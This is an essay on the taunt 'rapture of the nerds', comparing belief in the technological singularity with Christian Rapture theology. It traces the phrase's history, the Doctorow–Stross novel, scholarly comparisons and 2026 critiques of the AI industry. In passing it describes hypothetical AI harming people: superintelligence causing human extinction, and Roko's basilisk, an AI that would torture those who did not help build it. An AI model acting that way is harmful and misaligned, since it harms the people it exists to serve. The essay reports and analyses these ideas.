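# "Rapture of the nerds": is belief in the singularity a religion of the end times?

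## Where does "rapture of the nerds" come from, and what does it compare?

"Rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for belief in the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee or control. The phrase likens it to belief in the Rapture, in which many evangelical Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven as the world nears its end. It goes back at least to Ken MacLeod's science fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made it the title of a comic novel in 2012. Critics also make the comparison seriously, arguing that people who expect superhuman AI to transform or end the world have restated Christian prophecy in technical language.

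### The singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the singularity in 1965, before the phrase "rapture of the nerds" existed. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. One such machine does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement has to make possible, on average, at least one more. If improvements get harder to make faster than the machines get better at making them, progress flattens into an S-curve.

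Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity", which Stanislaw Ulam had used in 1958 when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge saw the singularity mainly as a limit on foresight, because people can't work out what minds much cleverer than their own will do. He did not promise that anyone would be safe, and in one section of the paper he considered whether the singularity could be avoided.

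The inventor Ray Kurzweil offered something closer to a heaven. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, dates he repeated in 2024. He also expects people to escape death through mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it runs there. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces Kurzweil's interest in future technology to the loss of his father, whom he is certain he will have back soon. It objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, let alone build a perfect simulation of a dead man from them.

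Only Kurzweil among the three writers offers eternal life, and the taunt fits his version best. A singularitarian is someone who expects the singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about or make it go well. Singularitarians may hold any of the three views or a mixture. The word "singularity" has also come to be used more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as part of one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

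### The Rapture

Eschatology is the doctrine of how history ends and what follows. Christian eschatology includes the return of Christ, the resurrection of the dead and the last judgement. The Rapture belongs to one Protestant version of it. The main biblical passage cited for it is in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where the resurrected dead and living believers rise together into the clouds to meet Christ. Many evangelicals associate this event with a final tribulation, a period of war and disaster. They commonly place the Rapture just before the tribulation, so that believers escape the worst. They expect Christ then to return and reign for a thousand years.

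Many Americans believe in the Rapture, so the taunt is most effective in the United States. *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999) described Rapture postcards, place mats and bumper stickers warning that the car would soon have no driver. It also cited a 1980s poll in which 39 percent of Americans agreed with the preachers Jerry Falwell and Pat Robertson that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow it.

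The thousand-year reign gave scholars the word "millenarianism" for the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. They also apply it outside Christianity, for instance to a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom without war or want in which people live for 80,000 years. Scholars also speak of a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of the last things without God. Serious comparisons between the singularity and religion usually refer to millenarianism in general. "Rapture" is narrower and more insulting, because it adds that a select group expects to leave while everyone else stays behind.

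### The phrase before and after MacLeod

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, the wording in *The Cassini Division* is "the Rapture for nerds", spoken by a character. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, an early review (Shalizi, 1999), quotes the same wording. The speaker seems to be the protagonist, Ellen May Ngwethu, mocking the posthumans whom the novel calls Outwarders, but this comes from one reader, Jef Poskanzer, who was writing from memory in 2012.

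In the context of the plot, the line is less of a verdict than people who quote it suppose. The Outwarders' singularity left ordinary humanity behind. According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Cassini Division*, posthumans copied people's minds by force, used the copies as slave labour to build a wormhole near Jupiter, and then sank into senescence. Ngwethu, who makes the joke, means to destroy its targets. She is a senior member of the force that watches over them for a socialist society, and that force is planning a pre-emptive strike (Glenn, 2020, *Diamond Age 75 (53)*). Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, pointed out that MacLeod's nerds "turned out to be *right*". The Rapture they had hoped for came, and it produced minds that were truly aware, where a sceptic might have expected software that only imitated awareness. Shalizi could not decide whether Ngwethu was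 humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. The economist Robin Hanson, himself a singularity enthusiast of a kind, still read the novel as an attack. "People like us are clearly the bad guys in the book," Hanson (2000) wrote in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, a message to the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would let them overcome ageing, death and other human limits.

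MacLeod probably did not invent the phrase. Stross wrote in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a public discussion on the online forum The WELL, that his friend MacLeod "says he acquired" it elsewhere, but Stross could not remember where.

The phrase may come from the Extropians list. In September 1997, before the novel appeared, Damien Sullivan, posting as The Low Golden Willow (1997), referred to "the Rapturists here" who wanted to spread the idea of the singularity. He was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 18 and later one of the best-known writers on the danger of superhuman AI, who had calculated that AIs would reach infinite speed three years after they matched human beings. The figure is the sum of a geometric series. If the first doubling of computing speed takes eighteen months, and the engineers behind each doubling are programs running on the newest machines, then the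 second takes nine months and the third four and a half, and 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … comes to 36 months. Sullivan asked whether Yudkowsky really did not believe in sigmoid curves. But Sullivan did not scoff at the singularity. He would gladly have uploaded himself into a civilization that respected the people who stayed behind, and he feared "being wiped out". A day later Yudkowsky (1997) replied to another member, Dan Clemmensen, who suspected that he too counted as a "singularity rapturist".

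Some members of that list had suspected even earlier that belief in the singularity could become religious. In December 1996 they argued in a thread called "Singularity-worship". Yudkowsky recalled that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg warned there that the concept could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky had found it incredible that anyone could read about the singularity and then sit back and wait. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) conceded the point after a professor who had read and liked one of his essays on the singularity talked of perhaps retiring.

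By 1998 the comparison was common. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses from that year, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of transcendental dreams, often accompanied by contempt for a society "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds". Damien Broderick, who had written a book on the singularity, remarked that people had heard such claims before, in revelations of "End Time and Rapture". Both men took the singularity seriously, and Brin thought it highly likely. Williams reported in 1999 that the Extropians had their own joking term, "the technorapture". The 1997 posts use "Rapturist" rather than "Rapture for nerds", so the origin of the exact phrase remains uncertain. But enthusiasts were making the comparison before MacLeod's novel came out, and several of them meant it as a friendly warning.

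"For nerds" soon became "of the nerds". Canavan (2008) quoted Stross crediting MacLeod with the second form and complaining that science fiction writers had made the singularity into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". In the same month, June 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Glenn Zorpette's opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, gave the nickname as "the rapture of the geeks" and traced it to the hope of uploading. He wrote that people have always yearned to transcend death, and that singularitarians expect the technology to arrive just in time for themselves. He acknowledged that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", and he did not think machine minds were a fantasy. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, all contributors to the issue,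 were confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but they doubted that uploading would come soon enough to save anyone then alive.

Another contributor, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), denied in *Singular Simplicity* that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. He thought his own lifetime had brought less. He also criticized the habit of extending curves. Brain-machine interfaces had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 people would send thoughts to computers as fast as they speak, ignoring the great concentration that each bit demanded. This is an objection to forecasts, and its strength doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.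 It is also incomplete. As a reader replied beneath the article, past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, which depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself. In September 2008 the law professor Richard Dooling used the joke in the title of a nonfiction book, *Rapture for the Geeks: When AI Outsmarts IQ*, which recounts the history of people's dealings with machines and looks with alarm at where they might lead.

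### The novel of 2012

Doctorow and Stross's novel *Rapture of the Nerds* joins two novellas, "Jury Service" and "Appeals Court", to a new third part, "Parole Board". (Some accounts call the first novella "Jury Duty", but the heading in the book is "Jury Service".) Stross dated the writing to 2003–2011 and said that they had not planned the original novella as part of a novel or as a critique of singularitarians.

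By the late twenty-first century in *Rapture of the Nerds*, most people have uploaded themselves into a cloud of computing machinery that fills the inner solar system. About a billion remain on Earth. The cloud "occasionally spams Earth" with plans for disruptive technologies, as the publisher's description on BookBeat puts it, and juries of ordinary people decide which to allow. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who distrusts any technology more advanced than a bicycle, is delighted to serve on one. He travels to Libya to serve and catches an infection that makes him the mouthpiece of an alien ambassador. He ends up in the cloud, testifying before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate the humans who still have bodies.

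Pawel Frelik, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, enjoyed its jokes about corporate mergers, online volunteers and a backward "Sovereign Christian States of America", but thought it had little else to offer. The anthropologist Beth Singler has found more in its treatment of religion. Singler argues that in fiction of this kind, humanity purifies itself of bodies, prejudices and superstitions, while religion survives as a vestige, parodied to warn present-day readers of dangers they still face. The Sovereign Christian States fit that description well. But Singler also concludes from ethnographic research that the singularity is itself an object of belief, which makes the parody awkward for singularity believers who laugh at it.

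The authors knew this, because they were laughing partly at themselves. Their earlier novels had treated the same hopes with much less irony. In Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), uploaded characters live through the remaking of the solar system, and in Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), people keep backup copies of their minds. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who also has a wider theory of "Apocalyptic AI", argues in *There and Back Again* that these two books helped to make radical visions of the future seem normal and so encouraged belief in the singularity and in immortality by uploading. He says that science fiction had rejected such promises in the 1980s. It is hard to show that the books affected readers, but the authors' recollections support Geraci's view that the books were sympathetic to these hopes. Earlier in the WELL discussion (Lebkowsky and Stross 2012),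 which included Doctorow and several readers, Stross said that the new novel tested to destruction ideas he had handled "rather less critically" in *Accelerando*. Doctorow admitted to an "ongoing" enthusiasm for transcendence through technology. When a reader said that he had expected something more savage, Stross replied that it is hard to savage dreamers in a setting where their dreams have already come true.

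### Three claims in one taunt

Stross also told the forum how he had changed his mind. Over the years he came to think that singularitarian belief was "*structurally* isomorphic with millenarian christianity", minus Jesus, and only then did he look into it and find what he took to be its actual Christian roots. Resemblance and descent are separate findings, since a belief can have either without the other. Sandberg's worry about cultishness and passivity was about what believers would do, rather than about either of these.

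The claim of **same shape** is that belief in the singularity is structured like Christian end-times belief, with an imminent break in history and a power beyond human understanding, followed by salvation or destruction. The claim of **common descent** is that believers in the singularity got their expectations, knowingly or not, from Christian end-times belief through a traceable line of writers and movements. The claim of **similar conduct** is that people who expect the singularity behave like members of doomsday movements, for instance in how they set dates, treat doubters and respond when a prophecy fails.

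## How far do the two beliefs match?

Scholars who compare belief in the singularity with Christian end-times belief have relied mostly on the books of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men expect machines to rescue people from death, and their views closely resemble the Christian belief. The resemblance is much weaker among people who fear that superhuman AI will kill everyone.

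### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci calls the hopeful version "Apocalyptic AI", meaning popular science that promises that mind uploading will make people immortal and that the dead will return as software. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner quotes Geraci's four-part definition in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012). Its writers divide the world in two, suffer from the division, expect a transcendent new world to abolish it, and expect purified bodies to live in that world. Geraci finds the same four features in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the Book of Revelation, for example, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and will set up a purified kingdom. Sin has tainted human beings, so they need new, angelic bodies to live there.

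*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) looks for the same elements in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. Their division is between mind and body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think, and Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Both men think technology will inevitably rescue people from these limits. Kurzweil bases this on a "law of accelerating returns", by which evolution, and technology after it, speeds up because each advance supplies the tools for the next. Uploaded minds would live in cyberspace, wear virtual bodies when they wanted them, and have enough computing power to simulate the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a neural pattern, so they would count an accurate simulation of a dead person as that person. In the end, machines would spread through space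 and turn the universe into one enormous thinking computer. Kurzweil is open about the religious side of this, and has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion.

Geraci's strongest parallels are new bodies and resurrection. Dualism fits less well. In ancient apocalypses, God's victory means defeat for those on the side of evil, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil replace evil with forgetfulness and decay, for which nobody is condemned. Geraci's sample is also small, and two of the four other authors he names in support fit poorly. Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and David Levy does not make clear whether anyone will upload their mind.

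The pattern also does not cover all of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies, minds and lifespans. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) distinguishes a strand that aims to enhance people now, through drugs, gene therapy and the like, from one that looks forward to immortality in machines. She calls the first "straightforwardly secular" and finds the apocalyptic mentality only in the second.

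Still, religion and robots can mix without producing this likeness. Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites for some of the first factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. These attitudes to machines are religious, but they involve no end of the world and no escape from the body.

### Kurzweil and the preachers

Geraci compares belief in the singularity with ancient texts, while Cole-Turner compares it with living American Christianity, represented by Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales may exceed 100 million. Of the three, only Lindsey fits the "rapture of the nerds" taunt. Jesus promised that "this generation" would see the end. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, so he expected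 the end within about forty years of that date. He follows the common order of Rapture, tribulation and thousand-year reign, but adds details. In his account, believers receive a "glorious new body" that neither ages nor feels pain. After the thousand years and a last rebellion, Christ loosens the atoms of the galaxy and puts them back together as a new heaven and earth.

Cole-Turner finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both believe the great changes will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil's stages run from today's accelerating technology through uploading to the singularity, after which intelligence fills one region of the universe and then the rest. Kurzweil also discusses John Smart's speculation that civilizations that have filled their region with intelligence create a new universe and leave this one, which reminds Cole-Turner of Lindsey's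 Rapture.

Cole-Turner finds that the two accounts differ mainly in what people do. In Lindsey's account, everyone except the Antichrist does almost nothing. Technology makes the ruin worse, and each person decides only whether to accept Jesus and escape it. In Kurzweil's account, human technology starts the process. Cole-Turner warns against overstating this difference, because superhuman intelligence soon takes over from Kurzweil's engineers. He also notes that the preachers' God exists from the beginning, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence arrives at the end, as a product of the universe.

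Warren thinks it pointless to speculate about the date, and he insists that God will improve people's characters but never turn them into gods. Bell imagines heaven as this world renewed, with human beings as God's partners in renewing it. Kurzweil shares Lindsey's timetable, but Cole-Turner thinks Kurzweil's confidence in a good outcome is closer to Warren's and Bell's. Lindsey's nearest secular counterpart is Vernor Vinge, who acknowledged that superhuman minds might not be benevolent.

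How closely the two beliefs match depends on which believers are compared, and a list that combines the views of different believers will exaggerate the match. First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, a post written on the eve of a Rapture predicted for May 2011, matches the beliefs on eight points, but few singularitarians hold all the views it draws on. It pairs the lion lying down with the lamb with transhumanists who want to raise animals to moral agency. For glorified bodies, it cites the biologist Lee Silver, who predicted that people would become purely mental beings.

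### Can anyone survive as software?

New bodies, victory over death and resurrection all depend on whether a person can live on as a program. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot disputed that anyone can in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), which discusses Kurzweil, Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. Suppose a machine scans a woman, A, and runs two copies of her, B and C. If a person is a pattern, then B and C are both A, so B is C. But B and C can lead separate lives, and someone could delete one while the other kept running.

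A defender might say that a single copy would be the original person and that the problem arises only when there is a second. Proudfoot replies that if a copy is a mere copy when another exists, it is also a mere copy when it is the only one. A defender could instead give up on identity, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, and say that leaving a copy behind is about as good as ordinary survival. That may be true, but it is less than eternal life.

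Resurrection also depends on somebody wanting to carry it out. Tipler thought the final intelligence would love us and therefore grant us immortality. Proudfoot calls this unjustified anthropomorphism. Theologians have long warned that people can't deduce God's moral attitudes, and the same caution applies to minds far more intelligent than ours. A believer who relies on their goodwill anyway has faith in a fairly ordinary sense.

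The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in a comment published with the essay, accepted the parallel with religion but called the puzzle about copies "analytic nitpicking". He argued that personal identity is vague and doesn't follow logical rules such as "if A is B and B is C, then A is C". He considered himself the same man he was forty years earlier only because he had continued without a break, even though his atoms, knowledge and personality had changed. A simulation made decades after his death would lack that continuity, as well as his body and surroundings. Heylighen therefore rejected resurrection by simulation, but he thought a person could in principle become immortal by replacing body parts with electronics one at a time.

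None of this bears on whether machines will surpass human beings. A superintelligent AI could exist, and be dangerous, even if nobody ever uploads their mind to a computer.

### Rescue or extinction

In a 2016 talk about fear of superintelligent AI, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the belief "a form of religion" and said that its nickname, the "nerd Apocalypse", was true. *Superintelligence* (2023), a short blog post, quotes the line as still accurate. Replacing "Rapture" with "Apocalypse" changes the comparison considerably. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes both the dream of Moravec and Kurzweil, in which technology frees the mind from a mortal body, and the opposite scenario, in which AI destroys everyone.

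That second scenario was much in the news in September 2026. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gilman (2026) writes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction this decade above ten percent.

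The table compares both versions with Lindsey's. The last column gives the outcome the AI-risk side expects if nobody finds a way to make superhuman AI safe.

| Feature | Lindsey | Kurzweil and Moravec | AI-risk side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Within about forty years of 1948 | Kurzweil: singularity by 2045 | Often within decades, perhaps within years |
| Break in history | Rapture, tribulation, millennium, new cosmos | Runaway progress, then a thinking universe | Human beings lose control for good |
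| Superhuman agent | God, opposed by Satan | Machines that people build | Machines that people build |
| New bodies | Glorified and ageless | Robotic or virtual | None |
| Victory over death | Eternal life for believers | Uploading | None |
| Resurrection | Christ raises the dead | Computers simulate the dead | None |
| Salvation and damnation | God saves some and condemns others | Salvation, with almost no damnation | One fate for everyone |
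| An elect | Those who believe in Christ | Those who live long enough, or whom machines can reconstruct | Nobody |

Three of the eight rows apply to fear of the singularity as well as hope for it: imminence, the break in history and the superhuman agent. Damnation applies only in a changed form, because the catastrophe falls on everyone and isn't a punishment. The other rows don't apply, including the escape from death and the chosen few who enjoy it. The superhuman agent is the most distinctive of the three that do. Imminence and a break in history are weak signs of religion on their own, since anyone who warned of nuclear war in 1962 feared both.

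People who work on AI safety also treat the outcome as open, since they think research, regulation or a halt to development might prevent the disaster. Lindsey, by contrast, believes God has settled the course of events, and Moravec and Kurzweil, as Geraci reads them, think progress guarantees the future they predict.

Two things blur the contrast. Some people who fear AI also hope for an enormously better future if the danger passes, and for them the missing rows come back as possibilities. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay on an acronym that lumps several such movements together, points out that the two attitudes often occur separately, since a person can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. A different kind of elect may also remain, made up of people who think they have a special task but don't expect to be spared if they fail.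 Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, writes that many members of the rationalist community, a subculture devoted to clear thinking, believe that a species-ending apocalypse may be close and see themselves as working from the inside to prevent it.

Some of the hopeful visions are menacing too. In Moravec's future, as Tirosh-Samuelson summarizes it, the machines eventually tire of looking after humanity and spread through the universe, and cyberspace swallows earthly life. Moravec regarded this as a fulfilment, but someone worried about AI risk could read much the same story as a description of the disaster they fear.

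### The AI companies of 2026

In 2026, critics extended the comparison from a handful of authors to an industry. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an opinion piece for the Washington Post, likens Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State that religious revivals repeatedly swept in the early nineteenth century. He says the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence", and their rivalry reminds him of feuding sects. He explains this as a shift in the technology industry's concerns from means to ultimate ends. As evidence he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

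The quotation shows that at least one influential person once held something very like a faith. But Shullenberger says that Yudkowsky later turned radically against AI. Yudkowsky still expected a superhuman agent but was no longer confident that it would be good, which is the difference between the last two columns of the table.

Later that August, Bucar (2026) took up the argument in TIME. *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* argues that technology leaders' "eschatology" is shaping how they develop AI behind closed doors. This claim is more about the influence of the leaders' beliefs than their likeness to Christianity, and it could hold even if the likeness were slight.

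Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, begins with Elon Musk's prediction that "money won't matter in 2036". Kahn reads this as a vision of the end times rather than an economic forecast. He finds it a convenient vision for a salesman, and compares Musk to a preacher who asks for tithes because the millennium is near. He also discusses a 2003 paper in which Bostrom considers whether we live in a computer simulation run by our descendants. Bostrom writes that the simulators would be "like gods" to the people inside, could reward or punish them, and might give them an afterlife.

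Kahn finds real religious parallels in the simulation argument, including divine judgement, which is mostly absent from Kurzweil. But that argument is separate from belief in the singularity. A person can expect superhuman AI without thinking that we live in a simulation, and vice versa. Kahn also overstates Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that survive almost never choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one. He does not argue that we are more likely than not to be in a simulation.

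Other critics concentrate on the superhuman agent. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) writes that SpaceX's pitch to investors depends on the claim that the industry will soon create "omniscient and omnipotent beings", though the adjectives are Maréchal's own. The machine that starts an intelligence explosion has to design better machines but does not have to know everything, and even Kurzweil denies that the singularity brings infinite powers. But some people in the industry use religious language without prompting. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Rayan Krishnan, who leads a benchmarking firm, says that people speak without irony of building a "machine god".

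In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes how Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church to worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced its revival in 2023, with a "couple thousand people" joining him. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. For these two men, the comparison with religion describes what they believe. Most of their colleagues have not founded churches, however, so the two are poor guides to what the rest believe.

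### The reply from the AI-risk side

Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, rejected the taunt in the title of an essay, "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". People on the AI-risk side who reject the comparison usually point to four differences: a physical mechanism, public argument, stated uncertainty and no reward for belief.

The mechanism is the intelligence explosion, which would need no miracle. That difference alone doesn't separate the two beliefs, because Kurzweil and Moravec also have a mechanism and their expectations still resemble Christian ones in most rows of the table. Singularity Weblog's *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* does treat the difference as decisive, on the grounds that the Rapture is about God and the singularity rests "wholly on logic and rationality". A mechanism does give people something to investigate, since engineers can measure whether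 AI is speeding up AI research and there is no comparable way to measure how close God is to acting.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) concluded in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that neither rational argument nor observation supported the belief, and that believers were therefore fideists, people who believe on faith alone. In the same year, the physicist Michael Nielsen showed how one could argue about the singularity rationally. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* he broke Vinge's idea into three claims: that people will build computers of at least human intelligence, say within a hundred years; that those computers will rapidly make themselves far more intelligent; and that this will transform the world beyond recognition. Each claim presupposes the one before, so the probability of all three is the probability of the first, times that of the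 second given the first, times that of the third given both. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance gets 12.5 percent for the whole. Critics can dispute any of the three numbers, and new evidence can change them.

Lindsey argued in public too. He said that prophecy should be judged by its record of fulfilment, counted more than 300 biblical predictions about the Messiah that he believed Jesus had fulfilled, and inferred that the remaining prophecies would also come true. The two sides differ instead in what they treat as open to revision. Lindsey could revise his reading of the Bible but not its authority, while Nielsen's argument doesn't rest on any text with that authority.

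People who warn of AI risk state their uncertainty, which separates them from Kurzweil as much as from Lindsey. Hubinger's figure of more than ten percent leaves a large chance that nothing of the kind will happen this decade, and prophets don't usually allow for that. Gilman endorses the complaint that the number came out of thin air, and it may well be a guess, but it still differs from a promise because it allows for being wrong.

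The last and plainest difference is whether belief decides who is saved. In Lindsey's account, God takes up believers because they believe. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had predicted it, and uploading, if it worked, would work just as well on a sceptic. Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills a day in the hope of living until the technology arrives, but if he survived that long, he would benefit whether or not he had believed in it.

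In one notorious exception, damnation does depend on how a person responds to the message. In 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. A benevolent superintelligence would want to have existed sooner, since it could then have done more good. It might therefore decide to torture everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, so that people who foresaw the threat would work on it. Some readers were badly upset, and Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of the idea. Epstein calls the scenario "AI hell", and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how it draws on older religious arguments, most famously Pascal's wager that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite. Epstein considers it a larger and more influential belief community than Levandowski's church, but offers no evidence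 that anyone organizes their life around it, and grants that many people who imagine such scenarios may be joking.

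## Does a religious shape or ancestry make the belief false?

Charles Stross, co-author of *Rapture of the Nerds*, has made two criticisms of belief in the singularity that readers often confuse. In June 2011 he gave reasons to doubt that the singularity would happen. A week later he wrote about where the belief came from, and he has returned to that subject several times. Only his reasons for doubt bear directly on whether machines will surpass people.

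### Stross's three arguments

Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* because readers of *Accelerando* kept taking him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He summed up his case by saying that Santa Claus doesn't exist. In the longer version, though, he was guessing at likelihoods, and he admitted that he could not prove that a human-level AI would never rapidly turn itself into something like a god, that uploading would fail, or that we do not live in a simulation.

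Stross's first argument is that nobody needs human-equivalent AI, which he thought would have to come before superintelligent AI. Human intelligence grew out of a primate's body and lasted because it helped that primate survive. People who pay for a machine want work from it, and have no use for one that is lazy or moody or has ambitions of its own. Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about where to go. He also expected ethical concerns to hinder development, since switching off a conscious program might be murder. He took from the novelist Karl Schroeder the idea of an AI whose sense of self is centred on the person it serves, and which would therefore have no wish to make itself superintelligent. He predicted "increasingly solicitous machines" with the intelligence of a servant.

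A reader soon pointed out beneath the post that Stross had discussed only AI built on a human template, and had not asked whether self-improving AI is possible in general. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to be better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't need moods or ambitions. Companies have turned out to be eager to pay for that design ability. Another reader said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build an AI with a will of its own tomorrow if they could.

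Stross's second argument is that uploading, though not obviously impossible, neglects the body. Hans Moravec himself had written that an uploaded human being would lumber through cyberspace like a deep-sea diver among acrobatic dolphins. Human minds evolved to live in bodies among other living things, and Stross suspected that the body would be harder to simulate than the mind and that uploaded people would keep longing for the natural world. He also expected a holy war, because a working upload would suggest that nobody has an immortal soul. If so, Christians would be among the fiercest opponents of a belief that supposedly descends from Christian hope. A commenter who believed in souls disagreed, saying that Christians had long been able to imagine intelligent beings without souls, such as dwarfs.

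Stross's third argument is about the hypothesis that we live in a simulation run by our descendants. He doubted that anyone able to run one would bother to simulate ancestors as primitive as us. His main objection was that the inhabitants of a simulation could not test the hypothesis. He also remarked that the hypothesis would suit a "postmodern high-tech religion", but his objection about testing does not depend on any connection to religion.

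Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity* that Stross's post was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson had his own doubts about the intelligence explosion, explained in an essay Stross had just linked to, but he complained that thoughtful enthusiasts already granted most of what Stross said. They agreed that people would design AI to be helpful, but that does not settle when it will arrive or how fast it will improve. They also agreed that unmodified uploads would lose out in the end, but those uploads might dominate for a long time first. And even if very few of our descendants cared to simulate us, there might be so many descendants that simulated people outnumbered real ones.

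Hanson suspected that Stross's distaste for singularity fans was keeping him from the main questions. A comment by Stross, quoted by one of Hanson's readers, partly supports this. Stross wrote that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen" but was "deathly tired" of fans demanding to know how soon they could upload. Hanson was right that Stross's post left the main questions about AI open. But Stross's practical conclusion was more modest. He thought it unwise to live on the assumption that any of these things would happen in his lifetime, and that conclusion requires only that they be unlikely.

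### A Russian librarian and seven movements

Stross's follow-up, "Federov's Rapture", was about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. According to Boing Boing's summary (2011), Fyodorov believed that humanity was on the way to perfection and that death was the clearest sign that it had not got there. A war on death would give everyone a common enemy. Victory would bring immortality to the living and resurrection to the dead, and the Earth would become so overcrowded that people would have to settle the oceans and space. Because human beings do the work in this scheme, Fyodorov is a closer match for Ray Kurzweil than the preacher Hal Lindsey is. Stross called Fyodorov's writings a taproot of Extropian thought. He ended by leaving readers to decide whether transhumanism was a secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity", and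 whether the answer should affect anyone's view of its validity.

Stross was less detached in November 2023, when he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a company proudly builds the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Stross opened with "a heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023). *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reproduces a longer passage, written just after the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in which Stross complains that very rich people are steering governments with "half-remembered fictions they read in their teens".

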